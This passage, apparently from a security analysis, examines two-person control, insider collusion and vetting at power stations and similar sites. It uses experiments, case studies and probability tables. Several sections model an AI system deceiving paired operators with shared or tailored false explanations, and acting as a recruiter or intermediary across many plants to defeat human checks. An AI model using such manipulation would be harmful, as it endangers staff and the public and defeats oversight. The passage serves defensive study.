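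These cases weaken Lee's argument, made about a secret robot army, that somebody in a large group will soon talk. But the thieves were coworkers who knew one another, and many took small amounts at a time. If a stranger asked two operators to damage a power station, they could much more easily recognize the request as a serious crime. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people who work together every day come to trust one another, which makes proposing a crime less risky. Two-person control can create that trust when it keeps the same pair together.

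The list covers only crimes that involved an insider, and guards committed 41 percent of those at sites that had guards. That is a large share for people whose job was to prevent theft. Guards can often reach the valuables and control the alarms, so an unwatched guard is a poor choice of second person.

The same study contains evidence for requiring a second person. In eight of the 62 crimes, having sole responsibility for something valuable helped the thief. A Nevada bank barred employees from opening the vault alone but did not enforce the rule, and a supervisor came back at night with two accomplices and took $2.7 million. After a guard let thieves into an electronics company's warehouse, the company stopped letting guards work alone.

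Screening did not prevent the one conspiracy at a nuclear plant, almost certainly the 1979 damage to fuel at Surry. The two men involved had served on the Navy's nuclear-powered vessels, passed the industry's recommended screening and taken a standard personality test. In a more serious case, Russia's security service said in 1998 that it had stopped a group of insiders from stealing 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a large weapons facility. Bunn and Sagan say that amount might have been enough for a bomb.

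Even so, few nuclear security specialists consider such groups likely. Bunn and Harrell (2014), in *Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World*, report a 2012 survey of experts from 18 countries with nuclear weapons or weapons-usable material. The experts rated possible adversaries from 1 (incredible) to 4 (highly credible). A single insider averaged 3.1, and a small group of insiders averaged 1.9. The experts from Australia, Hungary, India, Kazakhstan and Norway all rated a group of insiders incredible.

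Bunn and Sagan write that nobody in this survey rated the threat of multiple insiders as highly credible. The published answers show that one American expert did, but averaging the American answers hides that rating. The overall result is the same either way.

Bunn and Harrell interpret the low ratings as a sign of complacency, but there may be another explanation. Some respondents who said a lone outsider was not a credible threat meant that their defenses were too good for one to succeed. If some read the question about groups of insiders the same way, their answers reflect confidence in their defenses and are weak evidence of whether employees would conspire. That confidence would need separate evidence, since many nuclear security systems are designed to stop only one insider.

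### What a shared cause does to the odds

Correlation can make a recruiter much more likely to turn both members of a pair. Suppose, using a made-up figure, that a recruiter has a 1 percent chance of turning any given operator during one campaign, whether by paying, threatening or deceiving them. If the outcomes for the two operators are independent, the chance of turning both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. If the correlation between the outcomes is 0.3, the formula given earlier, *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*), gives a chance of about 0.0031, roughly 31 times as high.

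The difference becomes important across a whole industry. If each pair has a chance *q* of being turned, and what happens to one pair does not affect the others, the chance that at least one of 500 pairs will be turned is 1 − (1 − *q*)^500.

| Correlation within the pair | Chance that both are turned | Chance that the second is turned if the first is | Chance that at least one of 500 pairs falls |
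|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.0031 | 31% | 79% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100% | 99% |

The third column, which gives the chance that one operator has been turned if the other has, explains the results in the other columns. If the partners are independent, learning that one has taken a bribe doesn't change the chance that the other has been turned. A correlation of 0.3 raises that chance to almost one in three.

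A second person still helps at that level. On average, the recruiter would turn five of 500 operators working alone, but about 1.5 of 500 pairs. The second person therefore cuts the expected number of failures by about two-thirds, compared with 99 percent if each partner's chance of being turned were independent of the other's.

Correlation also reduces the proportional benefit of making each operator harder to turn. Halving each person's chance of being turned would cut the risk of both being turned to a quarter if the two were independent, but only to about half if their correlation were 0.3. Better screening and training would still be worthwhile, but they would reduce the pair's risk only about as much as they reduce each person's.

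### One message for everyone

Two operators can fail together even if they never discuss the matter and neither knows that anyone has approached the other. Suppose an AI system sends both the same false explanation for an unusual task. Most such messages are unconvincing, but one in 30 can fool 30 percent of the people who read it. Before anyone knows whether the message is a convincing one, each operator's chance of being fooled is 1 percent (0.3 ÷ 30).

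The chance that the message fools both operators is 0.3² ÷ 30, or 0.003, which gives a correlation of about 0.29. The correlation comes entirely from the message. If it has fooled one trained operator, it is probably one of the more convincing ones, so it is more likely to fool a second operator with the same training. To be independent, the partners would need different weaknesses, or at least to face different attempts.

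Sending that message to all 500 pairs changes the risk again, because the same cause can now defeat many pairs together. In 29 cases out of 30, the message fools nobody, but in the other it fools both members of about 45 pairs. The average is still 1.5 fooled pairs per attempt, but the chance that at least one pair fails drops to about 3 percent. Utilities would see a long run of harmless attempts and then many failures on the same day, when neighboring plants might not be able to help one another.

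An AI system could keep trying new messages. After 100 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one was good would be about 97 percent. But each failed round would show 1,000 people a suspicious message, and they would be harder to fool next time if plants shared their warnings.

An AI system could instead write a separate message for each operator, which would remove some but not all of the correlation. The messages would still come from one system with the same strengths and weaknesses, and the operators would still share an employer, a set of procedures and perhaps an AI assistant they both consult.

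### When the second person shares the bribe

Companies often fight corruption with the "four-eyes principle", a rule that two people must make or approve a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this rule in a standard corruption game and found that it increased corrupt behavior. Schikora also found that the wish to make as much money as possible dominated the messages team members exchanged while deciding, and crowded out arguments about the harm to others.

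Later work does not settle how far this result holds. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, counts two earlier experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which it reduced corruption. In Horten's own experiment, two potential bribe-takers faced one potential briber, and letting the pair communicate made no significant difference. This was a student's seminar paper, so it is weak evidence against Schikora's account of how talking changed people's decisions.

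The games also leave out much of what protects a power station. In the original version of the bribery game used in much of this research, a participant who takes a bribe harms other people and has a 0.3 percent chance of being caught and excluded from the experiment. A plant operator who takes money to damage equipment risks prison and perhaps the lives of colleagues, and the employer has usually screened both members of the pair. The experiments are therefore better evidence about fraud such as padded invoices than about sabotage. They do show that requiring a second signature may not reduce corruption when both signers can profit.

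Cheating together can also put honesty in conflict with loyalty to a partner. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied how this conflict affects the person who is supposed to check. Participants reported their own results on a task and could cheat for money, and each had a leader who could choose whether to check the report. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, felt closer to them, and trusted them with more money in a later game.

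In a second study, Karg and colleagues found that these benefits came from cheating in which the leader and the participant were on the same side, not from cheating at the leader's expense. A technician who lets a partner skip a step might earn goodwill in the same way, while a strict technician might seem unfriendly. A habit of leniency could later help a bribed partner, even if the lenient technician would never take a bribe. However, the leaders in the experiment had authority over the participants, and technicians of equal rank may treat each other differently.

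People behave differently when the other person's job is to expose them. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor might detect, report and penalize it. The researchers attribute the fall to participants expecting the monitor to expose them.

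The monitor's role was to report wrongdoing, whereas both bribe-takers in a four-eyes game can gain from it. Two-person control at a plant could resemble either arrangement, depending on what the second technician would gain or lose by reporting the first. A recruiter with enough money could try to change those incentives by offering the second technician a share of the bribe.

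## Designs meant to break up collusion

Security designers try to make collusion harder by controlling who the second person is, how the two come to work together, and what either gains by speaking up. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, Bunn and Sagan (2018) advise sites to plan for more than one insider where practical. They cite a Sandia study of major heists that found insider conspiracies were more common than insiders acting alone. Major heists are unusual crimes, but a site guarding something very valuable has to worry about them.

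### A second person with a different job

The Air Force requires everyone in a no-lone zone to understand the work, complete nuclear safety training and be specifically assigned to the task. Requiring them to understand the work stops a technician who is counting on an ignorant partner, but not one whose partner notices and agrees to go along. Two technicians with the same training, boss and pay may have the same grievances. The site also has to use two scarce specialists for one job.

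Separation of roles addresses collusion by choosing people whose interests differ. Pedersen, drawing on a 2013 study by Bunn and Kathryn Glynn, describes a casino practice called dual concurrence, in which two people from different departments must agree before anyone enters the vault or moves cash or chips. When staff count money, the observers often include a cashier and a member of the state's gaming commission. The same offer may not tempt both people, and they have had less time to learn whether they can trust each other with a crime.

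American missile submarines used a similar separation in the 1980s. Two teams of officers checked a launch order, and neither team included the captain, the weapons officers or the navigator. Crew members with no part in the launch sequence held the keys until the teams had finished. This would make it harder for a deluded captain to act, though everyone involved still served under that captain.

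Drug manufacturers supplement the two-person rule with product tests. Two employees must enter the vault together, and both must verify the weight of any controlled ingredient they remove. Quality staff then test random pills, which could expose a theft even if both employees lied about the weight. Such tests work much better against slow theft than against sabotage, because inspecting a turbine after someone has wrecked it cannot undo the damage.

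None of these arrangements protects against force. In 2007 a security technician with money problems forced his way into a California casino's vault with a gun, restrained four employees and left with more than $1 million.

### Two people in the cockpit

Airlines use a weaker form of two-person control, in which the second person usually cannot do the first one's job. Days after the Germanwings crash of March 2015, EASA (2015), the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines keep two authorized people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. A flight attendant could be the second person when one pilot left. U.S. airlines already did this, and Canada made it compulsory.

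Many European pilots objected to the rule requiring two people in the cockpit. EASA's *Summary of survey results on Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation* (2016) covers a survey in which, according to Pedersen, pilots made up 86 percent of respondents. A significant number said the rule created more risks than it removed. The pilots' union had pointed out that cabin crew might not have passed background checks as strict as those for pilots. In July 2016 EASA left the decision to each airline.

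German airlines dropped the rule in April 2017, as DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) reported. Their association argued that the rule helped hijackers because it opened the cockpit door more often and gave more people access. It counted 1,074 hijackings since 1931 and only four cases of murder or suicide by a pilot. Those totals are a poor guide to the decision because many of the hijackings happened before airlines reinforced their cockpit doors, and they don't show how many more hijackings would result from opening the door a few extra times. Pedersen's count of deliberate crashes by pilots is also higher, at eight or more.

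On February 17, 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot fainted while the captain was in the lavatory, and the plane flew unsupervised on autopilot for ten minutes with 205 people aboard (Stambaugh, *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted*, 2025). Spanish investigators concluded that the incident showed the benefit of having a second authorized person in the cockpit, and they asked EASA to address the matter (AirlineGeeks, *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision*, 2025).

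EASA restored its original recommendation on May 18, 2026. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites the experience of airlines and countries that had kept the rule, where the second person had not created a greater risk than that of a pilot being locked out. The recommendation is still not binding, and an airline can depart from it by showing an equivalent level of safety. The second person operates the door, raises the alarm if needed and stays out of the pilots' seats. Airlines should not use senior cabin crew for this role, because passengers would need them in an emergency.

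A flight attendant may not be able to tell an improper descent from a normal one, so this arrangement would fail the Air Force's test for a no-lone zone. It can still defeat a lockout, because the attendant only has to open a door. But EASA made the 2026 change mainly because of the risk of sudden illness, and there is little evidence on how well an attendant would resist a pilot determined to crash.

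### Rotation and mandatory leave

Organizations rotate staff between posts or partners to keep corrupt relationships from forming or lasting. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea with 54 participants, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could offer a bribe of up to nine tokens to a player acting as an official. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 tokens, and a manipulated one. The manipulated decision paid the firm 56 tokens and the official 30, before counting the bribe, and took three tokens from each of the other 16 people in the session.

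Abbink paired firms with new officials every round and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which the pairs never changed. The average offer fell 44 percent, from 2.93 tokens to 1.65. Officials chose the manipulated decision in 14.3 percent of rounds, down from 43.3 percent. With new pairs, a firm could not reward a helpful official in the next round, and officials who had received an offer were less likely to return the favor.

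In later experiments, rotation made officials less likely to cooperate with bribers, but its effect on bribe offers varied. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted but not the share of firms that offered them. In Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned fewer favors under rotation. German firms responded by offering fewer and smaller bribes, while Chinese firms changed their behavior less.

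These results apply only partly to a power station. Abbink's rotation separated the briber from the official, but rotating a plant's operators separates them from each other. A recruiter who works online can keep writing to an operator who has changed shifts. Rotation also worked in the game by removing the prospect of future bribes, which matters less to someone paid once for an act of sabotage.

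*The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* (Bergin 2023), a review of customs services, describes an economic model in which rotation can increase corruption. If clients can no longer get to know each new official, an intermediary may build those connections and sell them to many clients. An AI system in touch with operators at many plants could act as a similar intermediary.

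Field evidence on staff rotation is sparse and mixed. Moldova's customs service said that after it rotated 80 percent of the staff at one office in 2002, the office collected more revenue in a week than in the previous month. But corrupt networks in Serbia adapted quickly to new border crossings, and several rounds of rotation failed to end corruption at a customs division in Shenzhen, China.

Rotation also costs money and reduces skill, because people need training for each new post and lose their knowledge of the old one. At a plant, this can make the second person a less effective check, since an operator who knows how a particular pump normally behaves is more likely to notice something wrong. A cheaper compromise is to change people's partners but leave them on equipment they know. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advises governments on nuclear security, recommends switching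 the members of two-person teams to reduce complacency.

Mandatory leave is a brief form of rotation. Many banks require employees in sensitive posts to take unbroken leave, often for two weeks, while someone else does their work. This can expose a fraud that needs constant attention, such as the post office supervisor's daily signing of false totals. Mandatory leave does little against sabotage that takes an hour. The substitute must also be competent enough to notice what the absent person was hiding.

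### Drawing the pair at random

A plant can also choose each pair at random. Suppose two of a plant's 40 operators are compromised and managers draw two people every day for a sensitive task. There are 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 possible pairs, so managers draw the compromised pair on average once in 780 draws. But the chance of drawing it at least once in a year is 1 − (779/780)^365, or about 37 percent.

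| Compromised operators out of 40 | Chance of a bad pair on a given day | Within 30 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13% | 4% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.77% | 21% | 94% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 44% | 99.9% |

Random pairing is a strong defense against an attacker who must act on a particular day, but much weaker against one who can wait for two compromised operators to be paired. The risk also rises faster than the number of compromised operators, because four of them can form six different pairs and six can form 15. A shared cause that compromised several operators at once would therefore quickly erode the protection.

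Random pairing is meant to counter a recruiter who chooses targets deliberately. With permanent pairs, the recruiter can pick two partners and work on both, and each partner has years to learn whether the other might agree. Permanent pairs would be safer if operators were compromised at random. Two compromised people out of 40 would have a one in 39 chance, or 2.6 percent, of being partners, and if they were not partners they would never work together.

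The delay created by random pairing is useful only if the site might discover something while the attacker waits, because two compromised operators will otherwise eventually be paired. If each has a one-in-500 chance per day of confessing or being caught, the chance that they work together before either is found out is about 24 percent, even if the attacker is willing to wait indefinitely.

Late assignment strengthens random pairing by keeping each pair secret until the shift begins. A recruiter then cannot know which two people to approach for a given day, and the two have little time to conspire. The drawbacks are that everyone in the pool must be qualified for the task and partners have less time to prepare together.

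Both methods also give power to whoever controls the assignments. Bergin reports that a secretary in Mexico's customs administration sold a secret rotation schedule to criminal groups. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) describes a more elaborate case at Madagascar's main port, where software was supposed to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. Records from 2015 to 2018 showed that some inspectors handled declarations from the same customs brokers far more often than chance would explain. About 10 percent of declarations were assigned in breach of the rules. Inspectors cleared these declarations faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent, even though the declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion.

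Chalendard and colleagues think brokers paid computer staff or the port manager to get the inspectors they wanted, though they did not observe any bribes. When customs handed the draw to an outside organization, the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. They returned within months because somebody was withholding 7.2 percent of all declarations from the draw. A plant that relies on random pairing should therefore have someone outside the control room run the draw, and someone else check that every sensitive task went through it.

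### Who chooses and pays the checker

Random assignment worked better in the Indian state of Gujarat, where it was one part of a larger reform. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the existing rules, a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and dishonest auditors could lose their license. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and some audits cost less than taking the measurements would have.

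Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the engineers'.

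Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80 percent, and average pollution at the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports under the two systems and still found the improvement, which shows that the reform changed how auditors behaved without replacing them with more honest ones.

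Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much random assignment achieved alone. Some evidence from outside the randomized comparison suggests that the accuracy pay helped. The trial also concerned routine false reporting, for which auditors could lose their license, rather than sabotage. For two-person control, it suggests that the second person should not depend on the first, or on the first person's boss, for pay or future work, and that someone should occasionally repeat the check.

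### Approval from a distance and duress signals

The gang in the Northern Bank robbery could threaten everyone whose help it needed, but a third approver in another city would have been out of its reach. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, uses distance in this way. Pedersen describes how it divided a recovery key for part of the address system among trusted people around the world, so that at least five of them must combine their shares to use the key.

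Remote approval takes time and depends on a working connection, so it suits planned maintenance better than emergencies. Operators should still be able to shut down a dangerous machine without waiting for approval. The approver may also see only what the instruments show and what people on site report, and could approve a false account in good faith. A recruiter who works online can contact an approver 500 miles away as easily as one in the control room.

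A duress signal lets a threatened person call for help without the attacker noticing. It might be an ordinary-sounding phrase or a special code that opens a door and also alerts the police. The credit union procedure described earlier works the opposite way, with the colleague outside calling the police if no all-clear comes.

Duress signals are inexpensive, but a bribed operator will not send the warning, or will give the all-clear, and a deceived operator has no reason to send one. Even a frightened operator may keep quiet if a clumsy response could get a hostage killed. The two Northern Bank officials spent a working day among colleagues while the gang held their relatives, and a signal would have helped only if they had trusted the police to act discreetly. A site that wants employees to use the signal therefore needs to plan how it would protect their families and tell employees about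 the plan in advance.

### Rewards for reporting an approach

People who refuse a recruiter can help expose the recruiter by reporting the approach. If each approach has a 20 percent chance of being reported, the chance that ten approaches all stay secret is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. A recruiter who needs many attempts to find a willing operator is therefore likely to be exposed before finding one.

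This is why reporting may protect a site more than screening does. Suppose again that two of 40 operators would accept an offer, and that the recruiter approaches people one at a time in random order until someone agrees. If nobody reports the approach, the recruiter is certain to succeed, even if better screening replaces one of the two with someone who would refuse. If those who refuse report the approach 20 percent of the time, and the first report ends the campaign, the recruiter's chance of success falls to about 22 percent without better screening. Either adding that screening or doubling the reporting rate would then lower it to 12 percent.

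Two-person control helps further, because the recruiter needs both willing operators. With a 20 percent reporting rate, the chance of reaching both before the first report is about 3 percent. Screening also becomes more effective, because removing either of the two would stop the plan. As in the earlier example of 1,000 operators, contacting everyone at once would help the recruiter only if the site acted too slowly on the reports.

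The calculation assumes that each person decides independently whether to report. If nobody reports anything at half of all plants, and people at the other half report 40 percent of approaches, the average is still 20 percent. But the chance that ten approaches at a randomly chosen plant all stay secret rises from 11 percent to about 50 percent. Many plants could therefore have almost no protection without the industry-wide average showing it.

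A reward can make people more willing to speak up. It also gives the second member of a pair something to gain by exposing the first, which makes that person more like the monitors in the experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues. But a large reward might also tempt people to report approaches that never happened or accuse a rival. It would be safer to pay a modest amount for promptly reporting any contact, hostile or not, and make sure nobody suffers for reporting as the employee at Y-12 did.

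Rewards for reporting do not help if the operator fails to recognize the approach. If operators recognize only a quarter of approaches, a 20 percent reporting rate falls to 5 percent, and the chance that ten approaches all stay secret rises to 60 percent. If approaches look like routine requests from a supplier or a manager, operators may comply and report none of them.

A plant can partly solve this by requiring people to report certain events whether or not they suspect anyone. For example, it could ask operators to report any request from outside the normal chain of command to change a setting, skip a check or describe a colleague's duties. Most of the reports would be about innocent requests, and if each of the 40 operators made one a month, the security office would have 480 a year to read and answer.

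## Can bribery or coercion be detected in time?

If nobody reports a bribe or threat, the employer needs other evidence of it. Continuous evaluation, which the US government now usually calls continuous vetting, is a search for that evidence in records the employee does not control.

### How the system works

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which makes most of the government's clearance decisions, continuously vetted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets policy for people with clearances. Its *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) lists seven kinds of records that continuous evaluation software searches: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit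 reports and commercial public records.

The software applies standard rules to these records and alerts security officials when a record matches. A rule can combine several events. Federal News Network's *A better way for government to identify red flags, warning signs* suggests that several debts going overdue in a short period may be a better sign of financial distress than one late account. For arrests, agencies use the FBI's Rap Back service, which reports new police records that match an enrolled person's fingerprints. DCSA opened the service to more contractors in February (DCSA, 2026).

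An alert is only a lead. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, staff first decide whether it is valid and worth investigating. Investigators then gather the facts, and adjudicators decide whether the employee keeps the clearance. ODNI's rules forbid officials from acting on an alert without this follow-up, partly because the record may be about someone else.

The first step, getting an alert, can be fast. A contract listing, *Continuous Vetting Program Operations*, shows that DCSA has looked for a supplier of public records that could deliver alerts within 24 hours. But some financial records arrive later, because US banks have 15 days to report a cash transaction above $10,000 and generally 30 days to report suspicious activity after they notice it.

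Figures on the review of alerts conflict. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security took an average of 13 days to review more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and rated 2 percent of them high risk. The department's slides from a meeting six months earlier, included in the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), give averages of about 15 to 71 days across its branches and show only about 15,000 alerts among about 337,000 enrolled people. Half a million alerts in a quarter would be more than one per enrolled person, so the larger number may include raw matches that nobody needed to examine.

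DCSA hopes to shorten background checks with AI that makes very small decisions and passes them to a person, according to *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Trusted Workforce 2.0

Continuous evaluation is central to Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018. Under the old system, investigators re-examined clearance holders only every five or ten years. According to National Security Law Firm's *What is the new Continuous Evaluation Program for Security Clearance Holders*, automated checks in an Army trial of about 3,400 people found unreported damaging information on about 22 percent of them. The firm says about 3 percent had serious issues, such as domestic abuse charges and drug abuse.

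At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. The change probably affects the PRP, because its manual calls for a new investigation every five years.

By January 2025 agencies had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025). Progress has been slower with "public trust" staff, who could damage confidence in the government by abusing their posts but could not harm national security. Agencies were supposed to enroll all of them by September 30, 2025, and OPM's *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*, a memo from the federal personnel office, acknowledged that they had not finished. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives these enrollment figures:

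| Quarter | Whole vetted workforce | Public trust staff |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 72% | 27% |
| October–December 2025 | 74% | 34% |
| January–March 2026 | 74% | 35% |
| April–June 2026 | 78% | 54% |

The council overseeing the reform expects to enroll everyone by September 2028. It rated progress on managing risk "Poor" because improvements to continuous evaluation were late.

Enrolled people do not all get the same checks. Version 1.5 of the system added suspicious financial activity and foreign travel to the existing checks on crime and terrorism, according to DCSA (2022). Employees in national security posts now have version 1.5, but in March 2026 the Department of Homeland Security still had 210,417 people on the earlier version 1.25 and 126,375 on 1.5. Most of its enrolled staff may therefore not have had the financial check, which is the one most likely to reveal a bribe.

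The system finds things that people don't report. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide on a jobs site, puts the rate of new actionable alerts at about 1.13 per 100 enrolled people in the last quarter of 2025. These alerts concern matters that neither the employee nor anyone else had reported. If the rate held for all 4.18 million people, there would be about 47,000 such alerts a quarter. Investigators are struggling to keep up, and pending cases arising from alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

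The official statistics may be unreliable. GAO checked what seven agencies had submitted for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86 percent of the data on continuous evaluation were inaccurate or incomplete. This finding concerns the agencies' record-keeping, and the alerts themselves may be more accurate.

Officials also have to act on what they learn. In September 2026 an inspector general reported that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). The Department of Homeland Security disputed the finding and denied that the employees had gone years without appropriate vetting.

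### Ames and Hanssen

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in February 1994 and received about $2.5 million. His salary was less than $70,000 a year, but he paid $540,000 in cash for a house and drove a Jaguar. He passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991.

In November 1989 a colleague told the CIA's counterintelligence staff that Ames was living beyond his means, according to a 1994 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee. An investigator found several large cash transactions and no sign of a mortgage, but then left for a training course. Other work took priority, and officials accepted the story that the money came from the family of Ames's Colombian wife. In 1992 investigators compared his bank deposits with his meetings with a Soviet diplomat and saw that deposits had followed the meetings. The FBI arrested him more than four years after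 the colleague's report.

Today's software would probably have flagged those transactions, but officials would have learned little more than they already knew in 1989. Someone would still have had to check the story about his wife's family.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until 2001. His handlers paid him more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds and told him another $800,000 was waiting in a Moscow bank. Diamonds and an account in Moscow would not appear on an American credit report. The FBI had never given him a polygraph. When his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, raised concerns about unexplained cash in 1990, the bureau did not investigate.

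Hanssen also searched the FBI's computerized case files for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2003 that the system could record such searches but that the FBI rarely reviewed the records. Repeated searches for one's own name by someone with access to Russian cases would have been a more specific warning than a large bank balance, although a single search can be idle curiosity.

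### How much spies are paid

Ames and Hanssen were paid more than most American spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2017), a study for the Defense Department, examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offenses since 1947. Money was a motive for 41 percent of those who began before 1980 and 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s, but only 28 percent of the 67 who began in 1990 or later. It was still the most common motive in that last group, ahead of divided loyalties at 22 percent, though 68 percent of the group received no payment.

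An earlier Defense Department study, summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2008), found that 80 percent of spies since 1990 had received no payment and that apparently none had been paid since 2000. It also found that outside coercion was becoming less important. However, Herbig told The Washington Times (2008) that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to establish a trend.

These studies do not show that bribes seldom work. A quarter of Herbig's most recent group were caught before they could pass on anything, and perhaps before anyone could pay them. Even if none of that quarter received money, about 57 percent of the others were unpaid too. Sixty percent of the group had volunteered, so no recruiter had to offer them anything. The studies also cannot include people whose payments nobody noticed.

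Even a financial check that found all unexplained wealth, though, would have missed about two-thirds of the known recent offenders, because they were not paid.

### Small bribes to ordinary staff

Recent bribery cases at private companies look different from the Ames case. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support agents to copy customers' personal data. The criminals wanted the data to impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase in exchange for their silence. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

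The breach affected 69,461 customers, and Coinbase estimated that it would cost between $180 million and $400 million. A lawsuit alleges that one agent in India received $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. Coinbase said that in the preceding months its security monitoring had caught agents looking at data without a business reason, and that the company had fired them. In December 2025 its chief executive announced that Indian police had arrested a former agent.

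Another bribe led to a large theft in Brazil. C&M Software connects banks to the country's instant payment system. According to the São Paulo police, thieves first approached C&M employee João Nazareno Roque in March 2025, bought his login credentials for 5,000 reais, and then paid him another 10,000 to enter commands for them. On June 30 they stole at least 541 million reais (about $100 million) from one of the company's clients, roughly 36,000 times the 15,000 reais (about $2,800) they had paid him. Police arrested Roque within days.

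In both cases the criminals paid for information or access, which can seem less serious than wrecking a turbine. An operator might demand much more for sabotage, or refuse at any price. But the cases show that the size of a bribe depends on what the employee will accept, and may have little to do with the damage. A payment of $2,800 could look like a tax refund or the proceeds from selling a used car.

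The evidence that mattered was in the workplace. A bank could hardly have recognized the bribes as suspicious payments, but Coinbase could see that an agent was viewing accounts that no customer had asked about.

### One hundred bribed people in a million

Even a good financial check would produce mostly false alarms, because bribed employees are rare. Suppose an agency monitors one million people, 100 of whom have taken bribes. If its check flags 80 percent of the bribed people and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it will flag 80 people who took bribes and about 10,000 who didn't.

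| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bribed (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Not bribed (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The check would correctly classify 99 percent of the people it examined, but only one alert in 126 would point to a bribed person. In general, if *b* is the share of people who are bribed, *s* the share of bribed people the check catches and *f* the share of honest people it wrongly flags, then the share of alerts that are correct is *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). For half of the alerts to be correct, *f* would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 12,500.

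Agencies handle this by reviewing alerts in stages. A second check with the same error rates, independent of the first, would leave 64 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so nearly four in ten alerts would be correct. It would also raise the number of bribed people missed from 20 to 36. Real reviews are less independent, because an employee with unusual but legal income may look suspicious at both stages, and a good cover story can satisfy more than one official, as Ames's did.

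At ten hours per alert, the first round would take about 100,000 hours a year, or the work of some 56 full-time investigators, which is affordable for a workforce of one million. Keeping those investigators attentive is harder when 125 of every 126 people they look at have done nothing wrong. The guards at Y-12 stopped checking alarms under similar conditions. Alerts can also hold back honest employees. In September 2026, a security manager at the contractor MANTECH complained that unresolved alerts were keeping some staff from moving to new positions, Jamison reported.

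### What financial records cannot show

Credit reports and bank alerts cover the employee's own finances, so they may miss a recruiter's payment to a relative. Cryptocurrency payments may also leave no trace in the records the government checks. If someone else settles an employee's debts, the credit report improves, which an official might take as good news. The promise of a well-paid job next year leaves no financial record until the employee resigns, by which time the damage may be done.

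Threats are even harder to detect this way. The Northern Bank officials whose families were held hostage had received no money, so a search of their accounts that Monday would have found nothing unusual. A colleague might notice that a threatened person is frightened, which is one reason the PRP requires its members to report on one another. But an operator who believes the act is right, or doesn't realize it is harmful, may not even seem nervous.

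Sabotage at a power station or waterworks also leaves less time for detection than espionage does, because it may take only an hour. Ames spied for almost nine years, so catching him after one year would have prevented most of the harm. If a recruiter pays an operator on Monday and the operator acts on Friday, even a correct alert will probably still be waiting for review. If the recruiter pays after the sabotage, there is no payment to detect before it happens.

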